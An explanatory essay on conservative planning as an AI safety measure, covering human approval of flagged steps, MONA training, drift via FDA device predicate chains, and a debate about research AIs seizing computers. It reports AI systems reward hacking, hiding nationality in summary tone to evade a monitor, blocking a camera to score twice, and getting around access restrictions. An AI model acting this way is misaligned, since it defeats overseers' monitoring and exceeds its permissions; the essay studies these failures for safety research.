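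These rates change the best threshold. Suppose the person rejects 17% of dangerous steps among the first 50 questions and 5% after that, and the dangerous step is equally likely to come at any point. With 201 questions, the person rejects the dangerous step about 8% of the time when asked about it. The test flags it 90% of the time, so the procedure stops it about 7% of the time. A more lenient test might flag only 0.2% of harmless steps and 60% of dangerous ones. It would ask about 21 questions and stop the dangerous step about 10% of the time, because the person would still be paying attention.

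Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The study compares this to habituation, in which people stop paying attention to security warnings they see repeatedly.

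People seem to look harder at whole plans than at individual requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Users probably rejected some plans because they wanted something else, so the gap doesn't only reflect caution. It still favours flagging unfamiliar steps in the plan, as Arbital suggests, over interrupting the work at each step.

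Better explanations also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested four kinds of prompt, each on 120 unsafe requests and 120 legitimate ones. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a chronological log of the facts, and 24.2% with the same facts presented in terms of consequences. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the further gain from describing consequences was too small to rule out chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the consequences prompt. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to read closely than people who meet one dangerous request in 200.

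### Steps that nobody understands

Even an attentive person may be unable to judge a new kind of step. A cook can't tell whether a nanomachine will make a safe burrito, and the system flags the nanomachine because nobody has experience with it. The person then depends on the system's explanation. If the system chooses the explanation most likely to win approval, it may choose one that is persuasive but wrong.

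Yudkowsky warned of this danger in his 2022 list of principles, describing a machine that produces an incomprehensible plan and then looks for words that will put its operators into a state it defines as "understanding". He preferred that the plan itself have a reasonably short description in concepts the operators already use. That would help with the drain, where "this mixture may release chlorine" is enough of an explanation, but it would exclude many plans that depend on truly new ideas.

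Yudkowsky's list also suggests an answer to this difficulty. Checking a plan can be easier than making one, so a separate part of the system can check the plan against yes-or-no safety questions. One of his examples is whether a one-day task will have effects over the following year. The person then gets a "yes" or "no" to a question they understand, even if they couldn't follow the plan. He would allow this checker somewhat more reasoning power than the planner, because it can't act and can only raise a warning.

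The planner must not use the answers to improve its plans. Suppose the questioner wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. If the system submits a single harmful plan and stops when it gets a warning, the risk is 0.1%. If it keeps submitting new harmful plans until one passes, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 1,000 will pass. The same can happen with a human reviewer if the system revises each rejected step and asks again. After a rejection, returning to a familiar plan or stopping is safer. Recording answers creates a milder form of the problem, since the planner can also learn from the record what people tend to approve.

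Checking a plan can also be harder than making one. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a plagiarised novel, since plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect. A questioner can predict next year's effects only if its model of the world includes whatever causes them. In 1960, it would probably have answered "no" if asked whether leaded petrol had harmful long-term effects. Broad questions like this do at least save the designers from listing each harm separately, as they would have to with narrow questions such as whether a burrito contains ricin.

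## Dangerous combinations and gradual drift

Flagging doesn't protect against a dangerous plan that passes the resemblance test, because the system asks people only about plans that fail it. Such a plan could be an extreme case that the test permits, an unsafe combination of safe steps, or the latest in a long series of plans that each differ slightly from the one before.

### Extreme cases among permitted plans

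Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that a powerful search may find a dangerous plan that still counts as conservative. He said the idea of conservatism might be simple enough to have no such loopholes, but a powerful search can find even a rare one.

Suppose the test permits a million plans, ten of them are harmful, and those ten have the highest scores. A system that picks a permitted plan at random will choose a harmful one once in 100,000 times on average, while a system that picks the highest-scoring plan will always choose a harmful one. If a system draws several permitted plans at random and picks the best of them, the risk rises with the number it draws.

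| Plans drawn at random | Chance that the best of them is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| All million | 100% |

The test is the same in every row and is wrong about only ten plans in a million. Designers who checked it on a random sample of plans would probably find no mistakes. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick from the best 10,000 plans, so it would choose a harmful one once in 1,000 times.

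Precautions usually take time or cost money, so a score that rewards speed or low cost favours plans without them, although harmful plans don't always score highest. Suppose approved ways of roasting chicken vary in the thickness of the pieces, their starting temperature, the oven temperature and the cooking time. A rule that accepts any value found in an approved plan also accepts a plan that puts the thickest pieces, straight from the fridge, in the coolest oven for the shortest time. If one cook in 20 goes to each extreme, independently of the others, only one in 160,000 combines all four. But a planner scored on saving work and fuel chooses that combination, which leaves the chicken raw.

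Arbital expressed the hope that a conservative system would stay near the centre of the approved examples. That would help with the chicken, since a planner that preferred typical values would roast it at an ordinary temperature for an ordinary time. But the preference applies only when other things are equal, and they aren't if a less typical plan saves fuel. To keep the planner near the centre, designers would have to give typical values enough weight to outweigh the savings.

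### Plans that are the only one of their kind

Yudkowsky's remedy for loopholes like the earlier example of the supplier that never checks its invoices is to treat a permitted plan as exceptional, and so not conservative, if it is the only one with some special property that the search was looking for. But any chosen plan has at least two special properties, since the AI planned it and it has the highest score. A designer could tell the system to ignore these two, but there are many more. The counting behind the ugly duckling theorem shows that every plan belongs to some class that contains nothing else. Yudkowsky's version uses only the concepts that the system already has, which removes most of these artificial classes. It would exclude "is either plan 7 or plan 7" but probably keep "never checks its invoices".

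In the example of the million plans, if all ten harmful plans skip the same safety check, none is the only plan that skips it, so none is exceptional. The designer could widen the test to cover any property that fewer than, say, 100 permitted plans share. But a system that maximises its score always chooses one of the top few plans, and those often have something rare in common even when they are harmless. The wider test might then reject nearly everything the system chose.

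Examining why a plan scored well might work better. A nearby warehouse is an ordinary reason for a supplier to be cheap if 200 other approved suppliers are also nearby, but never checking its invoices is a rare one. The system would need a reliable account of what produced each score, and Arbital does not develop the idea into a procedure.

### Safe steps that are dangerous together

Bleach and acidic limescale remover are both ordinary toilet cleaners, but together they release chlorine gas. In the earlier blocked-drain example, the system proposed mixing two products in a single step, which a comparison with approved steps could flag. A cleaning plan might instead have separate steps for pouring in bleach at nine o'clock and limescale remover at five past. People have approved both steps for this purpose, so the plan contains no unfamiliar step.

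Comparing whole plans does not help either, because one extra step barely changes the distance between long plans. If the approved plan for the bathroom has 20 steps, including one that uses bleach, adding a step that uses limescale remover gives a distance of only 1 − 20/21, or about 0.05.

The planner could check whether each pair of steps has occurred together in an approved plan. A 20-step plan has 190 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. But a library of 1,000 approved steps has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most of these will never have occurred in an approved plan, and nearly all of them are harmless. If the system requested approval for every new pair, people would soon start approving them without reading. It could request approval only for pairs that affect the same object, such as two liquids that go into the same bowl, but then it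 would need a model of what each step affects.

Software agents already cause harm through sequences of this kind. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in project workspaces where earlier actions affect later ones. It measured how often harm came from a series of individually plausible actions rather than from one obviously unsafe command. The rate ranged from 5.7% to 37.6% across models and averaged 21.0%. A plausible action isn't necessarily an approved one, so these figures don't show how often a conservative planner would fail. They do suggest that checking commands one at a time would miss a good deal of harm. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), warns that a system can block unsafe single actions without ensuring that the whole task is safe.

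### MONA: judging each step without its results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a way of training agents that addresses some dangerous combinations. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself.

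Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of:

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA favours the action with the highest total of:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the second step depends on how many tests the program passes. In this invented example, good tests earn 0.9 for the first step, and the program then passes enough of them to earn 0.6, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests earn 0.8 because they seem to check slightly too little, but any program passes them and earns 1.0, for a total of 1.8. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. MONA favours good tests because it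 compares only the first-step rewards, 0.9 and 0.8. This works as long as the overseer rates trivial tests slightly lower, even if the overseer doesn't realise that they make the second reward easy to get.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not include checking whether they covered the problem. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but very simple, and programs that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA scored lower on the measured reward but produced better programs.

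In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and avoided the monitor by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the model wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote of "very little disposable income". With MONA, the model scored about 70%, the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

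The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, which let it push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but if it planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera again.

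### How much MONA helps

The experiment with tests is weaker evidence than it appears. Filan (2025), host of the AXRP podcast, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why trivial tests didn't earn full marks, since they were correct. Lindner thought the model that judged them probably tended to score thorough tests higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considered the model's scoring realistic, because a person would also find ten nearly identical tests odd. But it means the method worked because the model already gave lower scores to trivial tests, which were the first half of the trick.

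In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid the nationality, probably because it already tended not to mention it. The comparison between the two kinds of training still holds, but the penalty may have done little to cause the hiding.

MONA also depends on keeping results out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and rewarded the summary according to how that decision turned out. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed copy responded to it. Approval based on perfect foresight causes the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds a policy that earns as much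 as ordinary training could, so the policy will exploit any loophole in that reward.

Filan raised a case in which an overseer only partly understands a plan. The overseer might foresee that a new company structure will make a large profit but not that the profit comes from something shady, and would then approve the first step because of a result they misunderstood. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially if the approval came from a prediction market, where some traders would notice the profit and have no reason to mention its source. He thought it less likely when a person imagines how the plan would unfold.

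MONA almost always gets less measured reward than ordinary training, though in the programming experiment the measured reward was misleading. More seriously, it misses good strategies whose value no overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In January 2025, the researchers recommended the method for systems whose plans people can no longer judge. They didn't recommend it for the systems of that time, whose mistakes they considered limited and usually possible to correct, but agents have since become much more capable.

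A small follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), found a larger loss. It reproduced the main result on the grid, then replaced the ideal approval with several imperfect kinds, including approval a model learned from examples. The agents with learned approval never blocked the camera to score twice, but they also became much worse at the task. These were short pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

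MONA would stop a cleaning robot from learning to pour bleach to gain reward at a later step in a way nobody intended. It does much less to prevent a dangerous mixture that nobody sought. If the overseer doesn't know that limescale remover reacts with bleach, both steps earn approval and the robot pours both. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge in a blog post about MONA that the path to a disaster might be the one that looks best to people at every step.

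Step size also matters. If "clean the bathroom" counts as one step, the mixing happens within that step, so the overseer never judges the second bottle separately. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up something that people could not reverse. Shorter steps give the overseer more to judge and leave the agent less room to find good methods by itself.

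MONA is less strict than conservative planning in one respect, because the overseer may approve a step that nobody has taken before if its purpose makes sense. A conservative planner could use an overseer's forward-looking judgement to decide which new steps to add to its approved list. The overseer would see the plan's earlier steps as well as the new one.

### Small changes that add up

A list of approved plans grows as people accept new ones. If the planner compares each new plan only with the last one approved, small changes can add up until the plans are very different from those first approved.

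If each new plan replaces one more of the original steps in the five-step burrito plan, its distance from the plan before it is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 by Nguyen and colleagues' measure of actions.

| Number of original steps replaced | Distance from the last plan | Distance from the first plan | Sum of all the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
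| 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The last plan has nothing in common with the first. Anyone who accepted the first change of 0.33 would have no reason, by that measure, to refuse the fifth.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

The United States has regulated medical devices in a similar way for decades. Nearly all devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, known as its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, in a chain that leads back to devices sold before 1976, when a new law first required evidence that devices were safe and effective.

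Lefkovich, Rothenberg and Wang (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how repeated small changes in materials, power sources or the part of the body treated can produce a device that does not resemble the original at all. They write that in most cases laboratory testing deals adequately with small amounts of this drift.

DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant whose metal ball moved against a metal cup, went on sale without clinical testing because it seemed only to join parts of devices that people already considered safe. The manufacturer later had to recall it because it shed particles. According to Lefkovich and colleagues' summary, the implant combined three features, each of which the manufacturer had compared with a different earlier device. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg reported in 2013 that the implant's ancestry included 95 different devices.

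The hip was therefore an unsafe combination as well as a case of drift. Lefkovich and colleagues report that most academics trust comparisons with a single predicate in most cases, but many doubt comparisons that take different features from different predicates. A conservative planner could similarly require each new plan to resemble one approved plan as a whole. That would rule out a plan assembled like the hip, but the plan to use limescale remover would still pass because it adds only one step to the approved cleaning plan.

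More than 500,000 patients in the United States had received metal-on-metal hips by the time Rising and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence. One type had failed in nearly half of patients after six years. Until May 2011, the FDA had not ordered the manufacturers to study how the implants were performing, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

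Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied such chains for 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The average mesh cited predicates about 4.5 years older than itself, but its ancestry went back seven generations. Of the 400 ancestors, 97% descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976. Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that had been recalled for serious design or material flaws. Descent doesn't prove that the newer meshes shared those flaws, since a manufacturer may have changed the faulty part.

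Two 2023 studies in the medical journal *JAMA* looked at whether devices are more likely to cause harm when their predicates did. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. The FDA uses this class when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall.

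That percentage comes only from devices that failed, so it doesn't give the risk for devices in general. To estimate that risk, Kadakia and colleagues also studied later devices. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer ones. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as devices in a matched comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Some of the difference may still be due to the kind of device, because some kinds are hard to make safe whatever predicate they rely on.

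The other study found that devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, MedTech Dive reported. Devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled, which suggests some benefit from a long record.

None of this shows that approval by resemblance is worse than stricter review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 0.9% of devices cleared through 510(k) had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, within nine years, compared with 5.8% of devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's more demanding process. The FDA reserves premarket approval for riskier devices, so the comparison doesn't show that approval by resemblance is better either, but Class I recalls were rare among devices cleared that way. Stricter review also misses many problems. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits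 of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade later had serious recalls.

### How an AI planner differs

A medical device manufacturer chooses its own predicate, the earlier device its new one is compared with, and has a commercial reason to sell something new. A conservative planner would prefer the smallest departure from approved plans that achieves its goal, so it should drift less with each plan. It could also compare a new plan with every approved plan in its records. Lefkovich and colleagues, by contrast, had to follow 2,618 citations of 50 devices to trace the ancestors of one surgical robot.

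Seven generations of surgical mesh, however, took decades, during which doctors could report complications. An AI agent that adds each accepted plan to its list of approved plans could go through seven generations in an afternoon, before any slow harm appeared. The FDA also has an official system for reporting injuries and recalls. Without something similar, the planner's owners might never connect a harm with the plan that caused it.

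Each device clearance also authorises a product that thousands of patients may receive, so a hidden flaw eventually shows up in the statistics, but a plan may be carried out only once. So the recall figures are evidence that approval by resemblance can pass danger along a chain of approvals, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen with an AI planner.

### Three ways to limit drift

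One remedy is to measure each new plan's distance from the originally approved plans instead of from the most recently approved one. With a limit of 0.6 in the burrito example, the planner could replace two of the original steps but not three. This stops drift, provided that the distance reflects what matters, but it also makes the planner depend on the quality of the originals. The six old meshes had never had to meet any standard of safety or effectiveness, so a manufacturer who stayed close to them would still have been relying on devices that nobody had properly examined. The originals should therefore be plans that someone approved on evidence about the plans themselves, not on their resemblance to other plans.

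Another remedy limits the sum of all the changes. In the burrito example, the same limit of 0.6 would allow only one replacement, since the second brings the sum to 0.67. This rule is always at least as strict as measuring from the first plan, because the direct distance between two plans can't exceed the sum of the changes between them. It can also be needlessly strict, since a cook who switches from tinned beans to fresh and back again exceeds the limit but ends with the original plan. The rule is more useful for triggering a fresh review than for measuring danger, since many changes in a short time are a reason for someone to look at the whole plan again.

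Lefkovich and colleagues propose a similar trigger for devices: looking closely wherever the FDA's code for the type of device changes along a chain. The robot's ancestors came under 15 codes, including those for ultrasonic instruments and an operating table. A planner could likewise request a review when a plan for cleaning starts to include steps from plumbing, even if each change was small.

The third remedy is to remove precedents that proved harmful. Kadakia and colleagues' figure of 6.4 is the best evidence for it, although removal would help less if the risk comes from the type of device rather than the earlier devices it cites. A planner's owners could delete a bad precedent in seconds, but under the rules in 2023, manufacturers could still cite recalled devices, and Joseph Ross of Yale told Medical Xpress (2023) that ending this would require action by Congress.

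Deleting a harmful plan is not enough, because the harm may take time to appear. The three recalled meshes were on the market for three to five years before their recalls, and in that time they became predicates for other meshes. A ban on citing them afterwards would have left the later meshes in use. The owners would also have to recheck every plan that descended from the harmful one, which requires a record of the comparison that justified each approval. Zargar and Carr could not find this information for 128 devices, but a computer can store it automatically.

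All three remedies eventually require someone to judge a plan on its own merits. In an interview with UCSF (2013), Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip's ancestry, called for randomized clinical trials of high-risk devices. For a planner, the equivalent would be to try a changed plan in a simulation or on a small scale before using it as a precedent for others.

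## Tasks that need something new

How much a system loses by preferring familiar plans depends on the task and on how strong its designers make the preference. A cook with a good recipe loses little by sticking to it, but a researcher can't find a new treatment among plans that people have already approved.

### How heavily to weigh familiarity

One way to write the preference is to subtract a penalty from each plan's score:

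U(p) − w × D(p)

Here U(p) is the score of plan p, D(p) is its distance from the nearest approved plan, and w is the weight on that distance. Suppose the approved burrito plan is to buy everything from one shop, which has closed. The system considers three plans, whose scores and distances are invented for this example. The last three columns give each plan's total for three values of w.

| Plan | Score | Distance | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 50 |
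|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a nanomachine that assembles the burrito | 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 1 | −35 |
| Buy the ingredients elsewhere and cook them | 8 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 6 | −2 |
| Follow the approved plan to the closed shop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 1 the system still chooses the nanomachine, which has the highest total. At w = 10 it cooks. At w = 50 it drives to the closed shop, because every plan that would produce a burrito now has a negative total. The system switches to cooking at a weight of about 2.9 (2/0.7) and to driving to the closed shop at 40 (8/0.2), so any weight between those values works for this task.

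The same weight may not work for another task. Suppose someone asks the system to treat a disease that no existing drug cures. Designing a new drug scores 10 at a distance of 0.9, giving an existing drug that eases the symptoms scores 1 at a distance of 0.2, and doing nothing scores 0 at a distance of 0. With w = 10, the system cooks the burrito and designs the new drug, which is probably what its users want. With w = 20, it still cooks the burrito but does nothing for the patients.

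The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If distances run from 0 to 1, the penalty cannot exceed w, so the system will always choose a new plan that scores more than w points above the familiar one. Suppose a system earns one point for each pink car. Painting every car on Earth pink would earn it more than a billion points, but dismantling stars to make more cars could earn so many that no ordinary weight would prevent it. Keeping all scores between 0 and 1, as Yudkowsky advises in his 2022 list of principles, removes this problem.

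### When the goal needs a new method

A strict ban rejects every plan beyond a set distance, whatever its score. With a limit of 0.5, the system cooks the burrito and gives the patients the existing drug. It would never design the new drug, even if that would save a million lives. The limit also rejects the star-dismantling plan, however high it scores.

Yudkowsky wanted something more flexible than a ban, but his two descriptions of the preference differ in strength. In one, Arbital has the planner prefer cooking "ceteris paribus", or other things equal. Taken literally, this makes familiarity a tie-breaker, and the system would build the nanomachine because 10 is more than 8. The other allows nanotechnology only where the goal especially needs it, which suggests a rule like this:

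Among the plans that score at least t, choose the one with the smallest D(p).

With t = 7, the system cooks the burrito because cooking is good enough. It designs the new drug because no familiar plan is good enough for that task. It never drives to the closed shop. The system doesn't try to score above t, which matters little for a burrito.

However, the threshold now determines when a new method is necessary. If someone sets t = 9 for the burrito, only the nanomachine qualifies. Requiring near-certainty, such as a 99.99% probability that the cauldron is full, has the same effect. The designers should therefore base t on what the task requires, before anyone knows which plans can reach it.

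The system may also wrongly conclude that a task needs a new method. If it examines ten familiar plans and none reaches the threshold, it may turn to a new method even though an eleventh familiar plan would have worked. Searching the familiar plans thoroughly takes time, so this is a natural point for the system to flag the new step and ask a person.

### Competing with a less cautious system

Christiano objected on Arbital that conservative generalisation "still leaves you at a significant disadvantage relative to a non-conservative agent". He thought it more natural to look first for direct ways to make imitation effective, such as bootstrapping, where existing systems help produce more capable ones.

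The disadvantage matters most when someone else is running the less cautious agent. Suppose two firms use AI systems to improve their factories, and new methods raise output by 2% a month. One firm adopts each method immediately, while the other waits a year for approval. The cautious firm's output is then always about 21% lower, because 1/1.02¹² ≈ 0.79. If approval took only a month, the gap would be about 2%, so faster review would remove much of the disadvantage. But a firm that is 21% behind has a strong reason to drop the restriction, which would end the protection it provides.

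Arbital notes that a task-directed AGI doesn't need to be as powerful as possible to carry out limited tasks. This is a good reason to accept the limits of conservative planning when the task has a fixed end, such as painting the cars, but a poor one when success depends on an opponent. A system that defends a computer network with last year's methods, however well it applies them, may lose to an attacker with a new one.

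Christiano's preferred alternative starts with a similar difficulty, because a system that imitates people is also limited to what people do. It can go beyond that only if bootstrapping works, and each round of bootstrapping moves the system further from the behaviour people originally demonstrated.

### Agents that reuse procedures

On routine work, familiar procedures can be an advantage. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, tested an agent that learns routines, or workflows, as it uses websites:

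1. The agent attempts a task.
2. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it did, the agent's own model extracts reusable routines and replaces the details with blanks. "Dry cat food", for example, becomes a blank for any product name.
4. The agent reads the stored routines before its next task.

The test used GPT-4 and the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark with five websites. Wang and colleagues compared their agent with BrowserGym, which stored no workflows, and with SteP, which used 14 workflows that human experts had written for these tasks.

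| Agent | Tasks completed | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym, with the same page descriptions as Wang and colleagues' agent | 15.0% | 7.9 |
| BrowserGym, with fuller page descriptions | 23.5% | Not given |
| SteP | 33.0% | Not given |
| Wang and colleagues' agent | 35.5% | 5.9 |

SteP is the most relevant comparison for conservative planning, because people wrote all its workflows. It came within 2.5 percentage points of the agent that wrote its own workflows, so relying on a hand-written list of procedures need not lower performance much on routine tasks.

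Many WebArena tasks are variations on a shared template, which makes reuse easy. When Wang and colleagues kept only one task from each template, their agent still completed 33.2% of them, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym. The agent also built new routines from old ones. For example, it first learned to find a place by name, then used those steps to start a longer routine for finding the place's postal code.

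The agent sometimes made mistakes by following its stored routines. On a second benchmark, Mind2Web, it was better than an earlier agent at choosing the right part of a page but slightly worse at choosing what to do there. Wang and colleagues suggested that the routines encouraged actions that didn't fit the page, and that agents had trouble recognising when to depart from them. The researchers also let the agent run a whole routine as one fixed sequence of actions. This can fail when someone books a flight from New York and the website responds with a list of nearby airports, because the actions were set before the list appeared.

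This agent was not a conservative planner. It was free to ignore its routines, no person had to approve them, and a wrong judgement in step 2 could put a faulty routine into its memory. The results show that stored procedures can help, but not what happens when a system is penalized for departing from them.

*Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) reuses plans mainly to save time and money. A cheap language model reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation" for a request to average the numbers in a document. If the system has a plan stored under that keyword, it can reuse it. Otherwise, it makes a new plan and, if the plan succeeds, stores it with the names and numbers removed. But the keyword is a very coarse description for a safety test, since averaging published exam results and averaging salaries from a colleague's private file could both count as "mean calculation".

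*MAGNET* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that operate apps. It compares each new instruction with the names of stored workflows and keeps the workflows general so they remain useful after an app changes. Storage also has drawbacks. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that Wang and colleagues' store stays small because it grows only with the variety of routines. Another system, ReasoningBank, stores the reasoning from past tasks. Its store grows quickly and gives the model much more text to process.

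*SOP-Bench* (2025) is closer to conservative planning because human experts wrote its procedures. It turns standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that organisations give their staff, into more than 2,000 tasks across 12 areas of business. Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of the tasks with a method that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and the Claude 4 models did better with this method than the newer Claude 4.5 models. Current models may do better, but these results show that an agent can have a suitable approved plan and still fail to carry it out. The agent also has to find the right procedure, which *SOPRAG* (2026) describes as an open problem in industrial settings.

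These experiments measure performance, not safety. A routine that completes a purchase in fewer steps counts as an improvement even if it skips a check that protects the customer. The closest evidence on safety comes from an experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had built up a memory of successful repairs.

### Research and stolen computers

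Research is a harder test for the proposal than shopping on a website. In *context dependent consequentialism*, an undated and unfinished dialogue on the Alignment Forum, Jeremy Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss an AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. They disagree about whether such an AI would take over computers it had no permission to use if it needed more computing power.

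mattmacdermott thought it plausible that a system trained to imitate people would only learn to combine humanlike tactics in new ways. If the training data contained nothing like seizing computers, the system "just wouldn't think to do it". It might understand how to break into a server without ever using that knowledge in its planning. He compared this to a system that searches ahead when it plays chess but tells jokes by repeating ones it has heard, with no thought for their effect.

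Gillen replied that researchers constantly have to notice they lack something and find a way to get it. A system that had learned this pattern in thousands of situations would apply it to computing power too. It would look for computers, find some on a server, search for a password or trick someone into giving access, and try another route if that failed. He claimed that in any genuinely novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than this behavior does. mattmacdermott said he could not refute this.

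mattmacdermott's claim has a weak point in its condition. A model trained on a large share of human writing has read about many break-ins, so stealing a password is one of the humanlike tactics it could combine. In the OpenAI test of a long-running model, the model got around restrictions on outside access while it worked on a machine-learning contest. His picture fits better if a system has learned only from records of permitted research.

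Gillen's claim depends on what it means for one step to be further from the training data than another. He admitted that "different" had no clear definition and proposed measuring it by how the training method generalises. Later in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, he added that his conclusion should hold for almost any useful training method, given enough varied data. mattmacdermott replied with the example of the reversal curse, in which a language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The two questions seem equally close to the same fact, but one is much harder for the model, so people's intuitions about distance may not match how the model generalises.

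A conservative planner can use a different measure from Gillen's. Compare a step that proves a new theorem with one that logs in to a server using a stolen password:

| What the measure compares | New theorem | Stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| Physical actions, such as typing | Near | Near |
| Ideas found in the training data | Far | Near |
| Whether the owner agreed | Near | Far |

Gillen's claim is about the second row. If he is right, then for a planner that compares ideas with its training data, any limit that excludes the password theft also excludes novel research. A planner that compares permissions could allow the theorem and reject the theft, but its designers would have to decide in advance that ownership matters.

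They also disagreed about whether a trained restriction would last. mattmacdermott imagined training a system to prefer Jürgen Schmidhuber's style of research, and expected it to overlook some effective strategies as a result. Gillen thought that after six months of reading other people's work, the system might notice which kinds of idea it rarely had and try to correct this. A preference for approved methods could disappear in the same way if the system came to regard it as a bad habit. Gillen expected the preference to be more robust if it worked like part of the system's goal. He also thought putting such a constraint into an AI would be about as hard as giving it the right goal.

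Another of their examples, a system that never uses the letter "g" in its written reasoning, resembles a light penalty on distance. mattmacdermott expected the system to use techniques with names like "graph aggregation" less often. Gillen accepted that some change was likely for problems with many solutions, but he expected the system to find the answer if there was only one. A weak preference for familiar methods might similarly influence routine choices but be overridden on the hardest problems, where an unfamiliar method is most likely to be dangerous. The evidence for either view is thin, because they argued mostly from thought experiments.

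Familiar steps might also add up to a new discovery. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* considers a system made of many small agents. Christiano had compared them to people who each live for one day and pass on messages without seeing the whole task. Such a group might understand Chinese even if none of its members did. Similarly, it might not be aligned even if every member was. If a conservative planner can make discoveries by combining ordinary steps, it may also produce something dangerous that way.

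### New ideas and ordinary actions

Another possible answer to the competitiveness objection is to let the system think freely and restrict only its actions. A system looking for a new antibiotic could consider any molecule, but it would take only familiar actions, such as running simulations on computers it has permission to use and writing a report. People would then decide whether to make the molecule. This keeps much of the value of the research, because only the idea needs to be new.

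Sending a report is equally ordinary whether it recommends aspirin or a self-copying machine, but if the staff follow its instructions, they carry out the unfamiliar step. The planner therefore has to count what a report asks people to do as part of the plan. The staff also have to judge a molecule that nobody has made before, which is as hard as judging any other flagged step.

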